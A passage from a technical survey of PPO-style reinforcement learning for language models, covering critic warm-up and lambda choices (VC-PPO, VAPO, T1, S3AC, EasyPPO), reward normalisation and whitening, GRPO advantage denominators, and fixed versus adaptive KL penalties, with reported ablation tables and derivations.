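With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO solved 5.6% of AIME problems per attempt and VC-PPO solved 41.9%. With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO reached 48.8%. The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, which therefore combines the effect of the fixes with that of doubling the context.

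The amount of value pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues attributed the drop at 150 steps to overfitting. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpreted the fast phase as the critic learning the right range of values, and the slow phase as it learning which tokens help. If so, a very short warm-up would teach the critic only the range.

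The evidence for decoupling is less clear. VC-PPO scored 29.4% without it. That run's results on AIME and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science questions) are identical to those of a run in a separate sweep that used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic.

| $\lambda$ for the policy (critic at 1) | AIME accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
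| 1.0 | 29.4% |

If the two were the same run, the ablation shows that $\lambda = 1$ hurt the policy but does not show how much $\lambda = 0.95$ hurt the critic.

### Making λ depend on length

A month later, several members of the same ByteDance group extended the recipe in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They added five more changes to PPO, then removed each of the seven in turn and measured accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

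| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without a separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

Removing any of the other four changes left a score between 46 and 55. The two largest losses came from removing changes to how the critic learns. Without value pretraining, training collapsed in the same way as plain PPO, even with the other six changes in place. The seven losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between VAPO and plain PPO, so the changes depend on one another and the table can't be used to divide the gain among them. Three runs of the full recipe peaked at 60 or 61. A 35-billion-parameter model trained with a critic in 2026 has since reached 93.1 on the same problems, though from a much stronger starting model.

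The length-adaptive $\lambda$ replaces the fixed 0.95 in the policy's advantages with

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l},$$

where $l$ is the response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant. The weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ then add up to about $\alpha l$, so the advantage looks ahead over a fixed fraction of the response instead of a fixed number of tokens. Yue and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.05$. That gives $\lambda = 0.8$ for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000.

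Even so, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the early tokens of a long response. Its weight at the first token is close to $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, when $\alpha = 0.05$. The training signal for early tokens still comes almost entirely from the critic, which helps explain why VAPO fails without value pretraining. With $\alpha = 1.5$, which another group chose in 2026, the weight is 0.51.

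Other teams use $\lambda = 1$ throughout, as *AlpacaFarm* did in 2023 and two of the 2026 projects below did on much longer tasks. Their results don't refute the 12-point loss Yuan and colleagues measured at $\lambda = 1$, because the models, tasks and batches all differ. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantages contain all the noise the critic fails to predict, so the setting probably does less harm when the critic is good.

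### What warm-up achieves

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux terminal, sometimes making more than 300 tool calls on one task. They used a separate critic of the same size, $\lambda = 1$, and one attempt per task, so the critic supplied the only baseline. Before the main run, they trained for one pass over 14,601 other tasks and kept only the critic. They then recalibrated the critic for two more rounds before they began updating the policy.

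The warmed-up critic's explained variance never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run with a cold-started critic, explained variance began at −33.6 and was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps. At −33.6, the advantages had 34.6 times the variance of the rewards, so averaging away the extra noise would take roughly 35 times as many responses.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of warm-up, because the two runs also used different rewards, tasks and starting models. The earlier run rewarded only fully solved tasks and never beat its supervised starting point, a failure that could have happened with any critic. The later run rewarded each test passed and raised the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%.

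Improving the critic did not by itself improve the policy. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the rewards were the bottleneck. If nearly every hard task scores zero, a critic can predict those zeros accurately without giving the policy anything to learn from.

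Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, looked more closely at the first steps of critic training. They used a different policy loss from PPO's, but their critic learns in the same way. Let $h$ be the network's internal representation of the text so far, $w$ the weights of the new head and $e = V - R$ the prediction error. The squared-error loss then has the gradients

$$\nabla_w = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w.$$

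The value head's gradient scales with the hidden state $h$, which is large, while the gradient that reaches the rest of the network scales with the head's weights $w$, which are tiny in a new head. In a 35-billion-parameter model, the head had 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten critic updates.

Training programs usually clip the norm of the whole gradient, often at 1. If the head accounts for 99% of the squared norm, the rest of the network then gets a gradient of norm 0.1 or less. Shen and colleagues therefore raised the critic's threshold to 10 and gave the head very small initial weights, with a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the width of the network. For a width of 2,048, that is about 0.0005. The reward head in Huang and colleagues' project used $1/\sqrt{H+1}$, which is 45 times as large at that width.

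| Initial standard deviation of the head | Loss, first 20 updates | Loss, last 20 updates | Share of updates clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(H+1)$ | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 26.3% |

Rewards are 1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error, so a critic that always predicted zero would have a loss of 0.5. When the value head's weights were initialised with a standard deviation of 0.01, the critic's loss started well above that. After 342 updates most of the difference had gone, so a short warm-up should correct a poorly initialised value head before it can affect the policy.

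The case for looser clipping is weaker. The final loss was 0.20 with a threshold of 1, which clipped 99.7% of updates, with a threshold of 10, which clipped 12.5%, and with no clipping. This may be because optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels a steady rescaling. The imbalance is real, but these runs don't show that it does lasting harm.

Shen and colleagues also warmed up the critic on responses from policies of different strengths. They did so because a critic trained only on the starting policy's responses could learn that long answers fail, and then undervalue them just as the policy begins to get them right. Only 5.0% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 training steps. The critic trained on the mixed set predicted better early in training, and the policy's final average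 over seven benchmarks was 80.78, compared with 79.86 without the mixed set. But the mixed set was five times as large, with 327,680 responses against 65,536, so variety may not fully explain the improvement.

A critic trained this way can evaluate unfinished reasoning. In one example, its prediction rose when the response listed the possible values of a sequence, and again when the response identified which of them the question asked for. The critic also distinguished hard prompts from easy ones. Long failed responses had average advantages near zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones.

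### Why dropping unfinished responses backfires

Training can still collapse after the critic has been warmed up. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave every method they tested a 30-step critic warm-up and used $\lambda = 1$ for all but VAPO, which kept its own advantage estimator. Each existing method still collapsed on at least one task. The researchers traced the collapses to two problems in how the critic learns during training.

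Responses that hit the length limit cause one problem. The reward of an unfinished response is unreliable, so many teams leave truncated responses out of the update. With a critic, it matters whether the critic's update leaves them out too. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's prediction has no average effect on the policy gradient, but only when the average covers everything the policy might write. Once the update drops some responses, the prediction's effects no longer cancel.

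To see what replaces them, treat a whole response $y$ as a single action. Let $C$ be the event that the response finishes, $P(C)$ its probability and $b$ the critic's prediction for the prompt. The average reward of finished responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)}{P(C)}.$$

Differentiating this fraction gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid C\big] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\;\nabla_\theta \log P(C).$$

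The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over finished responses is $\nabla_\theta \log P(C)$. The policy's update, which uses only finished responses, is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid C\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C).$$

The last term changes how often the policy finishes. If the critic also trains only on finished responses, it learns to predict their average reward, $b = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, and the term vanishes. Training then improves the quality of finished responses but does not push the policy to finish more often. Suppose unfinished responses receive zero reward. A policy that finishes 90% of the time with an average reward of 0.5 earns 0.45 overall, while one that finishes 30% of the time with an average of 0.7 earns 0.21. Training only on finished responses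 favours the second policy because its average reward on those responses is higher.

If the critic trains on all responses, it learns to predict $b = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Finished responses usually score higher than the overall average, so the bracket is positive and the update favours finishing. The formula also implies that if the critic overrates a prompt, so that $b$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, the update favours running out of space.

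Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on coding problems that have graded scores, with a limit of 32,768 tokens:

- With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly.
- With truncated responses removed from both updates, the reward of finished responses rose, but the share of truncated responses approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.
- With truncated responses removed only from the policy's update, training was the steadiest and reached the highest overall reward, though truncation jumped and the reward dropped near step 160.

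The derivation predicts the second result, but it assumes an accurate critic, no clipping and a single decision per response. The exact identity need not hold for token-level advantages.

### Why noisy prompts dominate the critic

The drop near step 160 points to the other problem. Some prompts produce nearly the same reward every time, while others produce anything from failure to an excellent score. For a prompt $s$, the average squared size of the head's gradient is

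$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla_w \rVert^2 \mid s\big] = \lVert h \rVert^2 \Big[\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the critic's real error, and the second is the randomness of the rewards, which no critic can predict from the prompt. With unlimited data the randomness would cancel, but each batch in these coding runs contained only 16 prompts with 32 responses each.

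If two prompts have rewards with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.3, and the critic is off by 0.1 on both, the bracketed term (reward variance plus squared critic error) is 0.0125 for the steady prompt and 0.1 for the noisy one, a ratio of 8. If the critic's error falls to 0.02, the terms become 0.0029 and 0.0904, a ratio of 31. Noisy prompts therefore increasingly dominate the critic's updates as it improves. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their coding runs, where noisier prompts tended to contribute larger gradients, especially at later checkpoints. The trend was less uniform on mathematics.

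EasyPPO makes three changes to PPO:

1. It removes truncated responses from the policy's update but keeps them in the critic's.
2. It divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards in the current batch. In the example, with the critic off by 0.02, this reduces the ratio from 31 to slightly below 1. A floor on the standard deviation stops prompts with identical rewards from getting unlimited weight.
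3. It splits the critic's batch into four minibatches and clips each one's gradient separately. One extreme response can then distort only a quarter of the batch.

The third change is risky because a smaller minibatch averages out less noise. Without the reweighting, splitting the batch turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse, but with the reweighting, training was stable whether or not the batch was split.

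### How much EasyPPO improved on PPO

Zhou and colleagues compared EasyPPO with four alternatives on graded coding problems (FrontierCS), the 2024 AIME and question answering with repeated searches (Search-R1). The critic in one alternative, HL-Gauss PPO, predicts probabilities for 101 ranges of reward instead of a single number. The table gives each method's best validation score.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
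|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, truncated responses removed from the policy's update only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without its extra imitation loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO improves on PPO by 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points, or 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47% in relative terms. Each figure comes from one run per method and task. The 1.46-point gain is less than half a problem on the 30-problem AIME, so a second run could easily reverse it. VAPO's low scores also show that a recipe may transfer poorly, since VAPO had been the strongest critic-based method on the AIME in 2025 with a different model and longer responses.

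The evidence that EasyPPO is more stable is somewhat better. It was the only method that stayed stable on all three tasks. Comparing each method's best checkpoint hides this difference, because a run that collapses is still scored on its performance before the collapse. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the coding experiment three times with EasyPPO and three times with the strongest alternative. Two of the alternative's runs collapsed, and none of EasyPPO's did. If the two methods were equally likely to collapse, both collapses would fall on the alternative by chance one time in five.

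The critic's statistics were poor predictors of which runs would fail. On the coding task, HL-Gauss PPO's explained variance came close to 1 only after its policy had collapsed. The returns of a policy that always fails are easy to predict, so explained variance is useful only alongside the reward.

### When the rewards themselves are wrong

EasyPPO deals with rewards that vary because the policy's responses vary. A learned reward model can also score a response wrongly, and the critic learns the error. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit this damage with a critic that predicts a distribution of possible rewards at each token. Extra loss terms narrow the low end of the distribution, where false penalties might mislead the policy, and widen the high end to encourage exploration.

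In dialogue training with a noisy reward model, DVPO averaged 86.79% accuracy, compared with 85.20% for PPO and 86.26% for the baseline. DVPO therefore improved on the baseline by only half a point, and PPO scored about one point below it. After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.63% across science and mathematics tests, compared with 37.34% for PPO and 34.64% for the base model. Almost all of DVPO's gain came from the mathematics tests, since both methods averaged below 4% on the science tests.

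In DVPO, the value distribution affects the policy only through its mean. Zhu and colleagues run GAE on every part of the distribution and average the results into one advantage per token. GAE only adds and subtracts predictions, so this gives the same advantage as ordinary GAE on the mean. DVPO adds seven losses, each with its own weight to tune, and they can help the policy only by improving that mean.

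## What do reward normalisation and whitening change?

The scale of a learned reward is partly arbitrary, so most PPO implementations rescale it at some point. "Normalisation", "scaling" and "whitening" refer to at least five different operations, some of which change the policy's objective. In the table, $s$ is the reward model's score for a whole response, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ including the KL penalty, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation.

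| Operation | Formula | Source of the statistics | Does it rescale the KL penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising the reward model | $(s-\mu_D)/\sigma_D$ | Responses sampled before PPO starts | No |
| Reward scaling | $s/\sigma_{\text{run}}$ | A running discounted sum of past rewards | Depends on the code |
| Normalising and clipping | $\text{clip}\big((s-\mu_s)/\sigma_s,\,-\delta,\,\delta\big)$ | Current or past scores | No, if the penalty is added afterwards |
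| Reward whitening | $(r_t-\mu_r)/\sigma_r+\mu_r$ | All token rewards in a minibatch | Yes |
| Advantage whitening | $(\hat{A}_t-\mu_A)/\sigma_A$ | All token advantages in a minibatch or batch | Yes |

OpenAI's 2019 code used the first, fourth and fifth. Huang and colleagues reproduced that code in 2023, before their summarisation project, and describe how it standardised the reward model's scores. It sampled responses from the pretrained language model, measured the mean $\mu_D$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$ of their scores, and stored a gain $g = 1/\sigma_D$ and a bias $b = -\mu_D/\sigma_D$, so that a score $s$ became the reward $gs + b$. For summarisation, Huang and colleagues followed a later OpenAI recipe that shifts the scores so that human-written summaries average zero, but leaves the spread of the scores unchanged.

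### Rescaling the score changes the KL coefficient

Suppose the code multiplies the score by $c$ and leaves the KL penalty alone. If $K$ is the response's log-ratio between policy and reference model, PPO maximises the average of

$$c\,s - \beta K = c\left(s - \frac{\beta}{c}\,K\right).$$

Multiplying only the score $s$ by a positive constant $c$ gives the objective $cs - \beta K = c(s - (\beta/c)K)$. The factor $c$ in front does not affect which policy is best, so the effective KL coefficient is $\beta/c$. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation $\sigma$ makes it $\beta\sigma$. If the code multiplies both the score and the penalty by $c$, the objective is $c(s - \beta K)$, which has the same best policy as the unscaled objective. This changes only the scale of the rewards and of the values the critic has to learn.

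Without rescaling, though, the relative strength of the KL penalty at a given $\beta$ depends on the reward model. On the validation comparisons, the scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models had average standard deviations of 1.66 at 1 billion parameters, 1.36 at 2.8 billion and 1.91 at 6.9 billion. All three sizes used $\beta = 0.05$, so the penalty was about 40% stronger at 2.8 billion than at 6.9 billion, relative to the spread of the scores.

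Shifting every reward-model score by a constant preserves the differences between them but changes how they compare with any fixed scores the code assigns. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to any summary that did not end properly. For one Reddit post, a 6.9B reward model scored the SFT model's summary at −3.42 and the human-written one at −1.66, so a summary that never ended would have scored higher than either.

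### Whitening a 50-token response

Reward whitening acts on individual tokens, nearly all of which have a reward close to zero. Take a response of 50 tokens with a final score of 4 and ignore the KL penalty. The mean reward is $4/50 = 0.08$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{4^2}{50} - 0.08^2} = 0.56.$$

Each zero becomes $(0 - 0.08)/0.56 + 0.08 \approx -0.063$, and the last token's reward becomes $(4 - 0.08)/0.56 + 0.08 = 7.08$. The total is still 4, because adding the mean back preserves the array's sum, but every extra token now adds a negative reward.

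Whitening causes a problem when responses differ in length. Suppose a minibatch contains one response of 40 tokens and one of 60, both with a score of 4. The mean and standard deviation are again 0.08 and 0.56. After whitening, the total reward is 4.63 for the short response and 3.37 for the long one, although the reward model scored them equally. To match the short response's total, the long one would need an original score about 0.7 points higher, treating $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ as fixed.

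Rearranging the formula shows where the cost comes from:

$$\frac{r_t - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} + \mu_r = \frac{r_t}{\sigma_r} + \mu_r\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\right).$$

The first term harmlessly rescales score and penalty together. The second is a constant added to every token's reward. It is negative when the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1, which penalises length. If the final score were −4, the constant would be +0.063 and the policy would gain by writing more. If the score were 8, $\sigma_r$ would be 1.12 and each zero reward would become about +0.017. The direction of the length incentive depends on the reward model's zero point and scale, which its training loss does not meaningfully fix.

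Subtracting the mean without adding it back would increase the penalty in this example to 0.143 per token. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ without subtracting anything would remove the penalty. The 2019 code's `shift_mean` option is easy to misread. Setting it to false adds the mean back, although Huang and colleagues' 2023 write-up describes it the other way round.

### Shorter summaries and a lower win rate

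Huang and colleagues trained their summarisation models with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well.

The lower win rate therefore seems to come mostly from length. PPO's win rate rose with summary length, which could mean that longer summaries covered more of the post or that GPT-3.5 simply favours long ones. In the second case, whitening made the summaries shorter without making them worse for readers. The published length comparison for whitening uses one seed at 6.9B, and other seeds and sizes are plotted separately for the main runs.

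The per-token constant is a possible reason for the shorter summaries, but nobody has established it. The trained policies' example scores, such as the 4.5 mentioned earlier, have the right sign and size to produce a penalty. However, the published whitening function averages over the whole array it receives, including any padding. If the code pads short summaries to the full 53 tokens and keeps the whitened padding in the return, every summary incurs the penalty at 53 positions, so the total penalty no longer depends on length.

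The change in summary length could also come from the critic, because its first predictions are on the reward model's original scale, while whitening in the example raises the last token's reward from 4 to 7.08. A run that divides by $\sigma_r$ without subtracting the mean would help separate the two explanations. If the summaries returned to their usual length, the constant introduced by subtracting the mean would be the more likely cause.

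TensorFlow and PyTorch also compute the variance differently. TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$, while PyTorch divides it by $n-1$ by default. In Huang and colleagues' example with nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, the smallest whitened value is 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference is negligible in a batch of 512 summaries.

### Scaling compared with clipping

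Zheng and colleagues also compared ways of adjusting the rewards and found that dividing them by a running standard deviation made little difference to training. This is to be expected if the code also whitens advantages, because whitening cancels any factor common to all the rewards once the critic has adapted to it.

Normalising the scores and then clipping them made training steadier. Clipping removes the incentive to push a score past the threshold, because all scores beyond it earn the same reward. At $\delta = 0.3$, one of the thresholds tested, 76% of the normalised scores would be clipped to 0.3 or −0.3 if they followed a normal distribution.

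Clipping also limits how large a KL penalty a higher score can offset. With $\delta = 0.3$, the score can rise by at most 0.6, and a KL divergence of 12 cancels that gain at $\beta = 0.05$. No score increase under this clip could have offset the penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points in the two failed 1B summarisation runs.

Without a strong KL penalty, clipping seems to delay over-optimisation rather than prevent it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the run with $\delta = 0.3$ was stable for a while, but its training metrics kept drifting upwards, and they expected the same collapse in a longer run. Looser thresholds let the policy move further and reach higher rewards in the second half of training. Because the reward was a poor guide to quality, they could not settle on a best threshold and recommended combining a loose clip with other constraints.

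Clipping the advantages severely had a similar steadying effect, but the threshold was harder to tune. When Zheng and colleagues applied several adjustments at once, changes to the advantages conflicted with clipping of the value loss, which limits how far the critic's predictions can move in one round. Their training converged with two combinations: reward scaling with value clipping, and normalising and clipping both rewards and advantages with no change to the value loss. They advised against mixing these methods and preferred to control instability by adjusting the reward.

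Their final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips each group of scores using the mean and variance of past scores, then adds the KL penalty. Because the penalty comes last, $\beta$ sets its size relative to scores measured in standard deviations, which should make a given value easier to reuse with another reward model. But the historical statistics change during training. If the spread of raw scores doubles, the effective coefficient on the original scale also doubles, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

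### Whitening advantages

Subtracting a constant from every advantage is much safer than subtracting one from every reward. A constant subtracted from each token's reward adds up over the remaining tokens, so the policy can change its total reward by stopping earlier. Subtracting a constant from the advantages has no average effect on the first gradient step, because the constant multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which averages zero at every token. Dividing by the advantages' standard deviation, $\sigma_A$, then rescales the contributions of the score and the KL penalty by the same factor.

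Both statements assume that the mean and standard deviation are fixed numbers, but the code estimates them from the same responses it trains on, and with few responses the estimates are poor. Suppose a batch holds four responses whose advantages are 2, 1, −1 and −2. Whitened together, they become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If the shuffle puts the first two in one minibatch and the last two in another, whitening each minibatch separately gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, so training now discourages the second-best response and encourages the second-worst.

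For $n$ independent, normally distributed advantages, the estimated mean is typically off by $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation by a fraction $1/\sqrt{2n}$ of its true value. With 8 responses, these errors are 0.35 standard deviations and 25%, while with 512 they are 0.04 standard deviations and 3%. Counting tokens instead of responses makes the estimates look far more precise than they are, because all the tokens of a response share one score.

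*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports this problem. Standard PPO code whitened advantages within each minibatch, which made training unstable when minibatches were small. The AlpacaFarm implementation instead whitens across all the responses collected for a PPO step, 512 in the final setup, and then takes gradient steps on 256 at a time. The paper gives no measurements of the instability, but the change requires no extra computation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the same noise as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

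Even over a large batch, whitening gives the advantages unit variance whether or not they contain much information. When every response is about equally good, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and whitening enlarges them to the same size as real differences.

### Group, batch or no standard deviation

Since 2025, researchers have tested this drawback mostly in GRPO and related methods. These subtract the mean reward $\mu_g$ of a prompt's group of responses, then differ in what they divide by:

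$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{group}} = \frac{R_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}, \qquad \hat{A}_i^{\text{batch}} = \frac{R_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_B}, \qquad \hat{A}_i^{\text{none}} = R_i-\mu_g.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation within the group, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation across the whole batch. Dividing by $\sigma_B$ scales all advantages by the same factor, so it changes the step size but not the relative weights of the prompts. Dividing by $\sigma_g$ does change those weights, because $\sigma_g$ differs from prompt to prompt.

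Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out by how much when a response is simply right or wrong. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, $\sigma_g = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The prompt's first update is then

$$\sigma_g\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) \quad\text{with the division, and}\quad \sigma_g^2\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) \quad\text{without it,}$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and incorrect responses. Assume that the difference between these gradients has the same size for every prompt. A group with one correct answer in eight then gets 66% of the update of an evenly split group with the division, and 44% without it. Very hard and very easy prompts gain weight from the division, but they still count for less than prompts of medium difficulty.

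The division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.51 when each prompt has eight responses and rewards are right-or-wrong. The limit rises to 2.07 with 16 responses and 4.03 with 64. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to the difficulty of 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. For very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time received 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

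In the same simulation, the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts rose to 0.99 with division by $\sigma_g$ and 0.88 without it. This does not show that a language model would benefit, because each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning one prompt could not affect another. Since $\sigma_g$ is never above 0.5, dividing by it also at least doubles the step at a given learning rate, which may account for part of the gap.

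Dividing by $\sigma_g$ also fails to remove the bias that the group mean introduces, and only rescales it. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, among groups with both right and wrong answers, the advantage estimate is too low for correct responses to very hard prompts and too high for correct responses to very easy ones.

In most tests on reasoning models, the choice of normalisation made little difference when rewards only marked answers as right or wrong. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, compared minibatch normalisation, group normalisation and none, and found no significant difference in evaluation scores or in how response length grew. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compared three choices of denominator and adopted the batch standard deviation, which was marginally better.

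In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards had a larger effect on easy data. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. On the easy set, the policy soon answered almost everything alike, the standard deviation fell sharply, and dividing by it destabilised training. Removing the division fixed this. On the hard set, the rewards stayed varied, and training performed about the same with or without the division.

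Dividing by the batch standard deviation $\sigma_B$ seems more dangerous here than dividing by the group standard deviation $\sigma_g$. With right-or-wrong rewards, $\sigma_g$ in a group of eight is either zero or at least 0.33. In a batch where 99% of answers are correct, $\sigma_B$ is only 0.10, and it keeps falling as the policy improves. Subtracting the batch mean as well would give a wrong answer an advantage of about −10.

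Yet Liu and colleagues found that subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation worked better than using group statistics for both. They argued that dividing by the batch standard deviation makes updates smaller. This is true when a batch mixes hard and easy prompts, but not when nearly all answers are correct. Their accuracy curves show how results fluctuate within a run but not how they vary between seeds, so the ranking of the two methods is less certain than the explanation for the easy-data failures.

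Dividing by the group standard deviation $\sigma_g$ can do more harm when rewards are graded, because $\sigma_g$ can then be arbitrarily small without being zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training recommender systems, gives the extreme case. If seven of eight responses have the same reward and the eighth has a reward higher by any amount, their advantages are −0.35 and 2.47, the same as if one were right and seven wrong. When the tiny difference is measurement noise, the policy gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

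*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_g$, with multiplying by a fixed factor of 6, in both cases after subtracting the mean. Dividing by $\sigma_g$ would give rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. On open-ended tasks, the fixed factor led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. Some of the faster improvement may come from bigger steps, since multiplying by 6 gives larger advantages than dividing by $\sigma_g$ whenever $\sigma_g$ is above 0.17. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, also leaves out the division, on the grounds that its rewards already lie between 0 and 1 and that dividing would amplify noise in groups with nearly equal rewards.

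Replacing the group mean with the batch mean can hurt performance when there is no critic. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and documents. Subtracting only the group mean and then rescaling in a separate step gave the best results. Normalising over the whole batch made the advantages depend mostly on how hard each query was, and in one setting the trained model did worse than an untrained Qwen2.5-7B doing the same rewriting. PPO is less prone to this failure because it subtracts the critic's prediction for each prompt before whitening. This protection depends on the critic's accuracy, so a PPO run that whitens advantages over the batch while its critic is still untrained has the same problem.

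## Should the KL coefficient be fixed or adaptive?

With a fixed KL coefficient $\beta$, the reward penalty per unit of KL divergence from the reference model stays constant, and the divergence can vary. An adaptive method adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target. Published runs have succeeded with both, but neither reliably prevents sudden failures.

### What the penalty protects, and what it costs

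In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to continue book passages cheerfully, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and gave nearly the same continuation each time. When an entropy bonus replaced the penalty, the continuations varied but were still gibberish. The penalty therefore keeps the policy random and also keeps responses within the range where the reward model is valid. In these tasks, it also kept the text coherent, which labellers had not been asked to judge.

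The penalty does not correct errors in the reward. A bug in the same project reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. As a result, the policy wrote the kind of fluent text that labellers had been told to rate lowest.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a bound on how much damage drift can do. If the prompts stay the same and the reward model learned from the reference model's responses, then

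$$\text{average reward error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w]} \times \text{RMS error on the training data}.$$

Here $w$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, the average is over responses sampled from the policy, and RMS is the root mean square. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the RMS error is 0.1, and the policy now produces only responses that made up 1% of the reference model's output. If their relative frequencies stay the same, $w$ is 100 for each, so the first factor is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ and the bound is 1, the whole range of the reward. The KL divergence is then only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

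Results in practice are better than this worst case. Ziegler and colleagues let their policies reach a KL of 6 for vivid description and 10 for cheerfulness, and labellers still preferred their outputs to the original model's in 86% and 88% of comparisons, respectively.

Too strong a penalty prevents the policy from learning. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

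If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses and one has a reward one point higher, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ generates the better response about 22,000 times as often as the other. At $\beta = 1$ the ratio is only 2.7, so the worse response still has 27% of their combined probability.

### How the adaptive controller works

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ after each batch to hold the KL divergence near a target. In their released code, the rule is

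$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + e \cdot \frac{n}{h}\right),$$

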